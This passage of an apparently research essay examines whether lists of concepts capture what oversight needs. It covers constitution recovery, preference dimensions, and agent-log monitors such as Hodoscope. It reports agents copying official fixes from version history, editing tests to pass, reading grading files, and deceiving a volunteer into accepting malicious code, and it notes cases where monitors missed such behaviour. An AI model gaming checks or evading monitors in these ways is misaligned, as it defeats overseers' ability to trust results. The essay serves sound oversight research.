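The search for preconditions can detect a gap in the vocabulary because a single success without a concept rules that concept out as a precondition. A preference is looser, since someone who usually likes short replies will sometimes choose a longer one. Methods that summarise preferences therefore keep rules that predict most choices and tolerate exceptions. Some exceptions come from carelessness or chance and others from a concept nobody listed, but both look like noise.

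In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a constitution), and a model uses it to give feedback in training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), an influential early method, reverses this by trying to recover a constitution from feedback. The feedback consists of pairs of replies and a record of which one someone preferred in each pair. The method aims to find the list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

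First, a language model proposes principles that might explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm then groups principles with similar wording and keeps one at random from each group. Next, the model applies each remaining principle to the whole data set, recording whether the principle favours one reply, favours the other or isn't relevant. The algorithm discards principles that don't improve the reconstruction. By default, it also discards those relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, to remove rules that are too specific. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

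Unlike the game vocabulary, which is fixed before anyone sees the data, this one is built from the data. It is still limited, because the model can propose only what it detects in a pair, and when it later reconstructs the choices, it can't use anything the algorithm has removed.

GPT-4o matched human choices between chatbot replies about as often with a constitution as when it was simply told to pick the better reply. This is weak evidence for the constitution, since the model already shared most of the raters' preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the "preferred" reply was the one people had rejected. In unseen pairs, GPT-4o then matched 66% of the reversed choices with a constitution and 27% without one, so the constitution clearly gave it information it would not have assumed.

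A constitution's accuracy also depends on the model that reads it. With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels. The researchers call any such constitution a "lossy" summary and say that different constitutions can explain the same data.

### Ten or fifteen named dimensions

A more recent method makes the loss easy to see. A preference model usually represents each option as a long list of numbers and learns how much weight a person gives each number. Two options may differ in thousands of these numbers, so it is hard to tell which differences led to a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) replaces these numbers with a few named dimensions.

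Their process starts like Inverse Constitutional AI. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. The model then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use the comparisons to give every option a score. For each dimension, they find the direction in the original list of 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores.

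If δ is the difference between two options and V holds the K directions, the model learns only from the K numbers in u = Vᵀδ. When two options differ only in ways that no direction captures, u is zero and the model gives each option a 50% chance, whatever the person has chosen before. The model can't distinguish these options, just as a fixed set of terms can't distinguish two behaviours in the same cell.

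Discarding so much can still improve predictions. About 450 people made 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and about as many chose between films. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most. A short list of sensible dimensions helps because twenty choices are far too few to learn thousands of weights.

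The researchers also let some participants correct what the model had inferred about them, for instance by removing the statement that they love action films. Removing wrong statements raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films. Participants who judged films still preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, so people's approval of a description is a poor guide to its accuracy. Their approval also doesn't show whether the description leaves anything out, because participants could adjust the listed dimensions but not add one.

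Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for language models' replies, but did not test them with participants. These dimensions cover 6.2% of the variation between replies, compared with 15.1% for the ten dimensions for moral dilemmas. Low coverage alone doesn't prove that anything important is missing, because much of the variation may be in topic or wording. The list itself is more worrying, because it includes conciseness, structure, formality, sustainability and historical context, but no dimension named for accuracy, honesty or safety. A dimension labelled "practicality" might pick up a little of the difference between right and wrong answers, but readers couldn't tell that from the label.

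An earlier list included accuracy, so the concept was available. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for 18,319 human choices between chatbot replies. Accuracy was the third most common category and applied to 28.5% of the choices. The newer list omits it, but an overseer who noticed the omission could add it in a minute.

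### Named values and the effects of training

Developers also use lists of named values to decide what a model should learn, and it would help them to know which values change together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether this can be predicted from the values' descriptions. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They trained four open models on one value at a time, using two training methods, and measured how far each model's choices moved towards or away from each of the 66.

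The measure gives the share of the possible change that occurred. If a model acts on a value in 60% of test scenarios before training and 80% afterwards, it scores 0.5, because it rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. If it falls to 30%, it scores −0.5, because it lost 30 of a possible 60. The main results cover training on 49 values, because there was too little preference data for the others.

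The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one value would affect tests of the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation. The best methods based on the model's activations, recorded while it handled replies for and against each value, reached 0.45. The same text-comparison tool also did much better when applied to example replies instead of descriptions. The short descriptions therefore seem to be most of the problem, because they leave out the patterns of behaviour that training affects. An overseer who reads only the list of values would have little idea what else might change when a model is trained on one of them.

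Liu and colleagues also used a second set of 266 values, taken from an analysis of real conversations with Claude, to compare ways of grouping values. They did not train models on these values or test which set is the better vocabulary. They sorted the 266 values into four groups by activations, applied the same grouping to the 49 trained values, and checked whether values in the same group had similar training effects. This grouping beat random groupings by 2.61 standard deviations, compared with 1.62 for one in which a language model assigned values to 16 categories and 0.95 for the conversation study's original grouping, which was based on wording. For these models, choosing better groups improved an overseer's picture of the effects of training, even without new terms.

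Neither approach can show an effect on a value outside the test set of 66. The researchers drew these values from 211 statements in the constitution, using a language model to keep only those that describe a coherent trait, can be recognised in a single exchange, and have an opposite that an ordinary model would produce. The second condition removed behaviour that appears only over a long conversation or in tool use. The third removed values about not posing an existential threat to humanity, because models refused to write examples of the opposite. Some related values survived, such as refusing to help anyone get round constitutional limits on power, but the filter tends to remove the values whose violation would do the most damage.

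A milder form of this bias may explain why the 15 dimensions for chatbot replies do not include accuracy. Each dimension comes with a description of a typical person who prefers its low end, and it is much harder to imagine someone who likes false answers than someone who likes wordy ones.

### High accuracy and rare harm

A frequency cut-off can by itself remove a harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues began with 4,469 distinct preferences, merged them into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. These 21 contain more than 89% of the original preferences, but the cut-off would exclude a category that appeared in 183 of the 18,319 choices, however serious the harm it described.

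The researchers also asked 50 people to explain choices by picking from a list of possible reasons. The raters selected "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real preferences. That may be a fair estimate for everyday preferences, but it is weak evidence about rare ones, since each rater saw only 20 examples, which might not have included a dangerous reply.

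A rare harm has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pairs of replies contain one reply with an unsafe dose of a drug, and that people always choose the safe one. A set of rules about style reproduces 90% of the other 980 choices and, by luck, half of these 20, for an overall accuracy of 89.2%. Adding a perfect rule about unsafe doses raises this to 90.2%, a gain that is easy to dismiss. Inverse Constitutional AI would discard the new rule by default, because it is relevant to only 2% of pairs. A random sample of 65 pairs, the number that Findeis and colleagues used to generate constitutions in their main test, has a 27% chance of containing no unsafe dose.

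Including or omitting a concept that matters in a fraction r of cases can change accuracy by at most r. High accuracy on unseen choices is therefore good evidence that the rules predict common choices of the same kind. It bounds how often the rules are wrong, but not how much harm those errors do. A completeness score that averages over all cases has the same weakness.

Rules can predict every choice correctly and still miss a rare harm, because they can predict the right choice for the wrong reason. If the safe reply happens to be the shorter one in all 20 pairs, the rule "prefers shorter replies" predicts every choice without referring to safety. A model trained on that rule would favour a short reply with an unsafe dose over a longer safe one.

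An overseer can reduce the problem by measuring accuracy separately on harmful cases and by keeping rules about severe harms even if they rarely apply. Both steps require that someone has already recognised the harm in at least a few examples.

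## Monitoring agents for listed and unlisted misbehaviour

An AI agent leaves a log of the commands it ran, the results it got and often its written reasoning. A single log can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so people can't read every log. Overseers can give a monitor a list of misbehaviours to search for. Alternatively, the monitor can flag anything unusual, and the overseers can decide whether it is harmful.

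### Searching logs for stated categories

Inspect Scout, a tool that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, searches logs with "scanners" that each look for one thing. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and for calls to unavailable tools. Some scanners match text, while others query a language model.

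Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, show how such a category comes about. They ran agents on 40 hacking challenges and got surprisingly low scores. When they read some of the logs, they found agents refusing key steps as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They therefore wrote a language-model scanner to count refusals, with four categories from no refusal to persistent refusal.

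Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, starts from the user's own description. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) says that a user enters a rough idea of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and gets back a detailed rubric for deciding whether a log contains it. She adds that even people find it hard to agree on what sycophancy is. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model checks every log for attempts to open files that don't exist, then groups the attempts by cause.

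*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) classes both tools as supervised monitoring because the investigator must already have a behaviour in mind. That describes their main use, but neither tool requires a strictly closed vocabulary. Dubois and colleagues recommend starting with a broad query such as "identify any errors" and giving scanners an "other" category for unforeseen cases. In an example from Transluce's *Docent Agent* guide, a user asks why a model fails and gets clusters of failures that the user never named. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proposing and testing its own hypotheses across a whole collection of logs.

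Even then, the user's question limits the search. Someone who asks why an agent fails will read about failures and may miss cheating, which usually appears among the successful runs. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest also sampling successful runs that took suspiciously few steps.

### A judge that called copying routine

Real agents have copied fixes from version history, much like the invented coding agent with 1,000 runs. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs, some agents ran `git log`, which lists a project's commits, and found the official fix there. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the `git log` action from one such run, by a model called IQuest-Coder-V1, and asked it to look for suspicious or problematic patterns. Claude described the action as "a routine investigation step". It flagged the same action after they added a description of the exploit.

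This miss is better classified as a misapplied term, although Zhong and colleagues use it to argue that judges may fail to recognise completely novel misbehaviour. The instruction to look for suspicious patterns covered the behaviour, since a careful person who read the whole run would have seen the agent take the official fix. Overseers also had the concept already. Zhong and colleagues cite a public report of the loophole from September 2025, and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mentioned it in guidance later that year. The first prompt left out the specific term, so the miss would count as an unlisted term if the prompt had been a list of specific exploits.

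The judge was also shown only one action, not the later step in which the agent used what it had found. Programmers often run `git log` for good reasons, so "routine" was a reasonable verdict on that action alone. The second answer proves less than it seems to, because the added description named the command. A judge given that hint might flag every use of `git log`, and the paper reports no test on an innocent one. Showing the judge the full run without the hint would have been more informative.

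Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan have a second reason for distrusting such judges. In *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), a post announcing their tool, they say that monitors often accepted agents' sophisticated justifications for reward hacking. They therefore leave the final judgment to people and try to reduce how much those people have to read.

### How Hodoscope selects actions

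Their tool, Hodoscope, relies on misbehaviour usually varying between models or tasks. For example, one model may exploit a loophole that others don't, or a model may cheat on one set of tasks and work honestly on another. The overseer supplies logs from at least two groups, and the tool processes them in five steps.

1. **Summarise.** A language model reduces each action and its result to two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. A search through a project's files might become "Searched the codebase for a function definition", with the reason "For locating the implementation of a method". The prompt forbids names of files, functions and libraries, so that the same kind of action gets nearly the same summary in any project.
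2. **Embed.** A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar summaries.
3. **Map.** A standard algorithm called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones together. Smaller groups get extra copies of their actions during this step, so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.
4. **Subtract.** Each action counts as a small smooth mound on the map, and adding up a group's mounds gives its density f at every point. With K groups, the distinctiveness of group g at point p is Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of f(p) over the other groups]/(K − 1). If three agents have densities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point, the first agent's distinctiveness there is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.
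5. **Review.** A person opens points in the most distinctive areas and reads the original actions, or works down a ranked list. The most distinctive action comes first. Every later choice maximises a weight, which rises with distinctiveness, multiplied by the distance to the nearest action already on the list.

The distance in the last step saves the reviewer from reading ten near-copies of one action. An action with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.2 from an action already listed scores 0.2, so it comes after an action with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 1, which scores 0.5.

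No one has to describe what misbehaviour looks like at any stage. The whole process cost about $35 for 11,855 actions, and most of that went to summarising.

### The flaw in Commit0

In the Commit0 benchmark, an agent has to rewrite a real software library after most of its code has been removed. Zhong and colleagues compared logs from 15 models and saw a cluster of version-history commands that stood out for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark included each project's full history, and the agent was copying the original code from it.

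They reported the flaw, and the history was removed before new runs. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) gives the results from the organisation that ran the models.

| Model | Score before the fix | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
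| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a set of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight successes to three, and each of the other models lost two. A two-task difference between runs could easily be due to chance, especially because the table covers only models whose scores fell. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because its score fell the most, its runtime nearly quadrupled, and the researchers had seen the copying in its logs.

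Nobody seems to have known that Commit0 had this flaw, but the kind of flaw was familiar. CAISI's guidance had already suggested removing version histories from test environments, and a simple scanner for `git log` would have found the copying. Overseers could have described this behaviour but had not listed it for Commit0. The discovery is good evidence that Hodoscope can find a behaviour nobody asked about, but not yet that it can find one for which overseers have no concept.

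### How soon a reviewer reaches the problem

Zhong and colleagues also tried Hodoscope on two problems that others had already found. The first was the IQuest exploit on SWE-bench, where they compared IQuest with four other models. The second was cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original versions, and found separate clusters for changing tests, adding special cases to the code and keeping hidden variables to get past the tests.

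To measure the effort saved, they counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first one that was itself misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten repeats, each using a random half of the actions.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | IQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
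| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Random order does well on Commit0 because misbehaviour made up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions, compared with 3.3% of IQuest's and 1.1% of those on the impossible tasks. More surprisingly, ranking actions by how common they are within the group under review (third row) worked about as well as comparing groups on two of the three testbeds. The evidence for comparing groups therefore comes mainly from ImpossibleBench, where the result without comparison varied widely (the standard deviation was 72). A standard method for finding outliers did worse than Hodoscope on all three testbeds, with ranks of 4, 20 and 87, even though the researchers used the right answers to tune it. This method can identify actions that don't fit the other groups, but it can't distinguish isolated actions from repeated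 ones.

These ranks apply when the reviewer is already looking at the right group. On Commit0, a reviewer with no reason to suspect MiniMax-M2.5 might have to read the top action for each of the 15 models, which is still little work.

Relying on the ranks also assumes that the reviewer recognises the problem on reaching it. Fixed rules determined what counted, and for IQuest they counted any `git log` or `git show` command. Claude Opus 4.6, as the judge, had described one such action as routine. A person using the map has an advantage over that judge because they can see dozens of similar actions clustered in one model's area and may ask why. But the only reviewers in the case studies were the researchers, who study reward hacking. They needed less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each finding, and someone with less experience might not see a problem in the same cluster.

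### Adding six examples to a monitor's prompt

Once people have found a behaviour, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench with four language-model monitors. In the basic prompt, they told each monitor to use its own judgment about what counts as cheating, but also that changing tests is never acceptable. In the longer prompt, they added six agent actions picked from Hodoscope's clusters, such as changing the expected value in a test, and commented on most of them.

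| Monitor | AUC, basic prompt | AUC, with examples | Cheating caught at 5% false alarms, basic prompt | The same, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weakest monitors and hurt the strongest. GPT-5.4-mini's AUC changed only slightly, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of cheating it missed rose from 14% to 42%. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gain in AUC but still caught no cheating at that rate.

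Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular hacks and reason less broadly. If so, stating twice in the prompt that the list was not exhaustive didn't prevent this. The choice of examples may also be to blame. One shows an agent widening a check in ordinary source code, and a monitor that starts treating such edits as suspicious could flag honest work. The researchers didn't vary the number or choice of examples, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

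CAISI staff, by contrast, found that reviewer models did best when given concrete examples of the behaviour to flag, and they wrote a separate list for each benchmark. They published no figures with this advice, and their reviewers were models from 2025 or earlier. But their lists also included examples of what not to flag, whereas all six of Zhong and colleagues' examples show cheating. Counterexamples may keep a list from distorting a strong monitor's judgment, which would be easy to test.

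### When a broad word works better than a list

A capable language model was trained on text about cheating in exams, sport, accounting and software, so the word "cheating" conveys far more to it than six examples can. A list may even lead the model to look for fewer kinds of cheating, if it treats the examples as a guide to what the overseer cares about. A weaker model has learned less about cheating, or fails to connect the general word with a particular line of code, so an example helps by making that connection.

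AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the broad word "cheating" for any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by an unintended route. Using a language-model monitor, AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat. The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target, and probing the test software for leaked answers. AISI describes its figures as lower bounds. It estimated how often the monitor missed cheating from cases that people had already identified, so the estimate can't cover kinds of cheating that nobody had recognised.

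Kezendirane (2026) found in *Hacking or Just Failing?* that a broad definition can still fail on an unfamiliar case. The case involved an agent that processes orders and sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. If the agent has finished two of the four required orders, its score is 50%. If it then adds two orders from another batch and completes them, its score rises to 67%, although it has done no more of the required work.

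Kezendirane gave five scripted runs with this trick to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under two prompts. One prompt defined manipulation as either of two other tricks only, and the other defined it as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding real progress. Gemini flagged none of the five runs under either prompt, and none of 25 new runs under the broad definition. In 16 of its first 20 judgments (five runs, two prompts and two versions of the log), it correctly described the extra orders but didn't identify their effect on the score.

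As with the deception probes, the type of miss depends on the definition. The trick was an unlisted term under the narrow prompt, which did not cover it. The broad prompt did cover it, but the judge misapplied the definition. This judge was a small, cheap model running with minimal reasoning, and a stronger one might have recognised that the trick fit.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, seemed to do better. It flagged all 25 of the new runs and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs. But its explanations described things that had not happened, so its success was probably luck. When Kezendirane gave it extra structured evidence, it flagged 15 of the honest runs too.

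In runs by a real agent, two fixed rules for known tricks caught all 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. Gemini with the broad definition caught nine attempts and also wrongly flagged one honest failure. The two methods together caught all 14 and raised no further false alarms. Overseers can therefore keep the judge's instruction broad and still get the benefit of a list by running the listed checks separately.

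### What Hodoscope can overlook

Hodoscope's main signal disappears when every group behaves the same way. If all 15 models had copied from Commit0's history equally often, subtracting one density from another would have shown no difference at that point on the map. Comparing whole models has the same weakness. The overseer also has to choose groups that are likely to differ in the misbehaviour, which requires some idea of where it might occur.

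Very rare behaviour may not form a visible cluster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from July 2026 in which agents were given a hacking challenge and open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Most came from a sustained effort by one agent, which invented identities and used them to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. These few actions could easily be lost among the ordinary ones on a map. AISI found out because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. This monitoring worked without any concept of an agent deceiving a volunteer, but it raised the alert only after the activity had begun. AISI concluded that monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught it sooner.

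The summaries are a further limit, because the prompt that produces them is also a vocabulary. It determines which details are kept, though it doesn't list misbehaviours. Zhong and colleagues adjusted it on 19 ordinary coding actions until similar actions got similar summaries. The summaries help, since without them the first problem on the IQuest testbed came at rank 31 instead of 3. But they omit file names. An agent that reads the file containing the test answers and an agent that reads any other file may both get the summary "Read a range of lines from a source file", which would put them in the same place on the map.

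This gap could matter in practice. *AgentSpy*, a tool described in 2026 that records the files, programs and network connections an agent uses, found that agents had read the grading files in 7% of runs that passed all their tests. A reviewer who opens the original action in Hodoscope can still see the file name, but only after something has drawn attention to that point.

Hodoscope also maps actions one at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of ordinary actions. On Commit0, reading old commits was unusual enough by itself to stand out. If honest agents had read them just as often, a reviewer would have had to follow whole runs to find the copying.

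### Describing what an agent should do

Overseers can also describe correct behaviour and flag departures from it, instead of naming kinds of misbehaviour. CAISI gave some of its early reviewer models the intended solution to each task and asked them to flag any successful solution that differed. This check can catch a trick nobody has thought of, because the trick only has to differ from the intended solution. CAISI accepted many false alarms at first and used the flagged cases to refine its criteria.

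*AgentSpy* applies a similar idea to the record of what an agent's programs did. Besides the reads of grading files, it found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of runs that passed every test. A test of the final code would have counted these runs as ordinary successes.

This approach works best when the task has a known solution or a narrow range of normal activity. An open-ended job, such as researching a market, may have thousands of acceptable routes, and an overseer who flags every unfamiliar one will soon have too much to read. The approach also misses harm an agent does while following an expected route. For example, the agent can open the right files, run the right programs and still write a false figure into its report.

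## Testing whether a vocabulary is sufficient

Before a company relies on a list of concepts, it will want to know whether the list covers what matters. Descriptions written with those concepts can't show what they leave out, so the test needs outside evidence of what is missing, such as a recorded outcome, a reviewer's reading of the raw record, or a planted case. More computation doesn't remove this need, but some tests use the outside evidence much better than others.

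### The completeness score

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues measures how much of a model's accuracy remains when a classifier can use only the concepts:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, with equal numbers of each, and gets 95% of them right. A classifier given only the company's concepts gets 80% right, and random guessing would get 50%. The score is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.30/0.45 = 0.67, so the concepts recover two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

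In the original method, each concept is a direction in the model's activations. The researchers measure how strongly an input's activations point in each direction and discard everything else. They then train a small network to rebuild the activations from those few numbers, and the model's remaining layers turn the rebuilt activations into an answer. The definition refers to the best possible rebuilding, but in practice people train one network and hope it comes close. A low score can therefore result from poor training or a missing concept.

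If the score is low, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, suggest labelling more concepts, but the score doesn't indicate which ones or how many. In their example, each of m concepts is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, and the model answers yes if an odd number are present (the logical operation XOR). The score is 1 with all m concepts but 0 if any one is missing, because the missing concept reverses the correct answer half the time. A company that started with none of these concepts and added them one at a time would see no improvement in the score until it added the last one.

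Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, later proved that the training is unnecessary in the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept and a model that answers yes or no. They use the model's own answer as the target. Let h be +1 when the model answers yes and −1 when it answers no, and let c record whether the concept is present. The best accuracy from the concept alone is

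½ + ½ × [P(present) × |average h when present| + P(absent) × |average h when absent|]

Suppose the concept is present in 40% of cases. The model answers yes in 90% of those and in 20% of the rest, so the average of h is 0.8 when the concept is present and −0.6 when it is absent. The best accuracy is ½ + ½ × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84. This equals one minus the lowest possible error across cells, with the model's answer in place of an engineer's verdict. The theorem doesn't cover longer lists, but a company with enough data can still add up the share of cases with the more common answer in each cell.

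### How a high score can hide a rare harm

The formula can also give a useless vocabulary a high score when harm is rare. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.5% of cases, a model detects it perfectly, and the only concept in the vocabulary is the result of a coin toss. The average of h is −0.99 for both heads and tails, so the most accurate rule is to call everything harmless, which gives an accuracy of 0.995. If the company takes chance to be 0.5, its completeness score is (0.995 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.99, even though the coin toss contains no information about the harm. The company should instead use the accuracy of always giving the more common answer as its baseline, which brings the score down to 0.

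A better baseline doesn't help when the harm is a small part of a broader category. In the first example, an improved vocabulary might match the model's accuracy except on one kind of harm, which makes up 0.5% of conversations. If the model catches every case of this harm and the concepts miss them all, accuracy from the concepts is 0.945. The score is then 0.445/0.45 = 0.99, even though the concepts miss all 50 cases in 10,000 conversations. Yeh and colleagues also define a version of the score for a single class of cases. It would reveal this failure, but only if someone had already labelled those 50 conversations as a separate class.

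The score also depends on the question. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts that scored 0.97 for a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. That score corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% from the concepts alone. The same four concepts might be useless for finding reviews that contain threats. An overseer should therefore measure completeness against verdicts about harm rather than the model's own task.

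A high score also doesn't guarantee that people can name the concepts. The method found the four concepts in the model's activations, and the researchers then looked at typical phrases to interpret them. One concept was plainly negative, with words such as "worst" and "awful". Another seemed to be about the plot, without praise or criticism, but adding its typical phrases to reviews raised the model's average prediction from 0.516 to 0.594.

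Finally, the model and the concept classifier can be equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. If each is right 90% of the time but they make their errors on different cases, they disagree on 20% of cases and the score is still 1. When the aim is to explain the model, using the model's own answers as the target, as Feng and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### Concept scores that carry more than their names

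A concept's score can contain information beyond what its name describes. Researchers have studied this mainly in concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. The first stage of these models uses the input to predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings and the shape of its beak. The second stage uses only those concepts to predict the answer, such as the bird's species. In principle, a person can read the concepts and see what the answer is based on.

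Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. reported in 2021 that the concept layer can pass on more information about the answer than the concept labels contain, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model that screens medical replies scores each one from 0 to 1 for "hostile tone". In training, the first stage might learn to give 0.61 to a safe reply and 0.62 to one that recommends an unsafe dose. The second stage can use this difference, but a person reading either score learns only that the reply is fairly hostile. A completeness test on these scores would give a high result even though no concept on the list covers doses.

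*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines a concept as leaking information about the task if I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the predicted concept, C its true value and Y the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *CBM-Bench* (2026) turns the difference between the two sides into a score by dividing it by the total uncertainty about the answer, setting negative values to zero and averaging over the concepts. A score of 0.05 means that the predicted concepts remove, on average, about 5 percentage points more of that uncertainty than their true values would.

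A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's concepts show how it reached its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs in a single training run each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.0017. But the fourth design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't have to carry extra information, and reading them would not show a person what the answer was based on.

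Other recent tests interfere with the concepts directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The labels keep their frequencies and correlations but no longer relate to the image or the answer, so any remaining accuracy must come from leakage, meaning information other than the concepts themselves. In the paper's tests, a "label-free" model, which needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly because its second stage predicted the answer from the exact values of the concept scores. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

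*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses a simpler check on a standard set of bird photographs. The researchers trained one classifier on the continuous concept scores and another on rounded scores, and attributed the loss of accuracy to information hidden in the decimals. They also examined a design that keeps a list of internal numbers for each concept as well as the score it displays. A classifier using the internal numbers was 5.30 percentage points more accurate than one using the displayed scores in one setting, and 16.34 points more accurate in a harder one.

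An overseer can use the rounding check by computing completeness twice, once with continuous concept scores and once with those scores rounded to yes or no. In the running example, if accuracy is 0.93 with the continuous scores and 0.78 with the rounded ones, completeness is 0.96 and 0.62. Not all of the gap is leakage, because rounding also removes the real difference between "very hostile" and "slightly hostile". The strictest version of the check uses concept labels from people who don't know the outcome. Keeping the outcome hidden makes sense for rubrics too, because a language-model judge that detects an unsafe dose might lower the reply's clarity score. The total score would then look informative, but someone reading the form would try to fix the writing instead of the dose.

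Swapping the vocabulary is another useful control. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting*, built a model that recognises and forecasts activities in videos through 128 named concepts, such as "coffee grinder" and "filled mug". They made a separate list for each of three data sets, then replaced all three with one generic list. Accuracy in recognising the current activity fell from 76.6% to 74.2% on videos of people making drinks and from 51.7% to 51.0% on breakfast videos, but rose from 47.0% to 49.5% on a third set of cooking videos. Accuracy on these tasks therefore hardly distinguishes a tailored vocabulary from a generic one. This may be because each concept's score is the similarity between a phrase and a stretch of video, so any 128 varied phrases might give the model enough numbers to work with.

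### Comparing verdicts with and without the vocabulary

A company can also ask people to judge the same cases with and without its vocabulary. This requires reviewers with enough time to read full records, but no recorded outcomes.

1. Draw a random sample of cases, and add extra ones from the largest cell that the vocabulary treats as harmless.
2. Give one group of reviewers only the descriptions, and ask which cases are acceptable.
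3. Give another group the raw records without the list of concepts, and ask the same question.
4. Have people read every case on which the groups differ and write down what the second group saw.

The worst result is a cluster of cases that look fine in the descriptions but that readers of the raw records reject for the same reason. Verdicts can change substantially, as when the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment preferred a different model without the rubric.

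The rate of disagreement means little without a comparison, because people who read the same raw record also disagree. If two such readers differ on 8% of cases and the description group differs from them on 9%, most of the disagreements are probably noise. One of the others could still be serious, so people should read every disagreement instead of reporting only a percentage.

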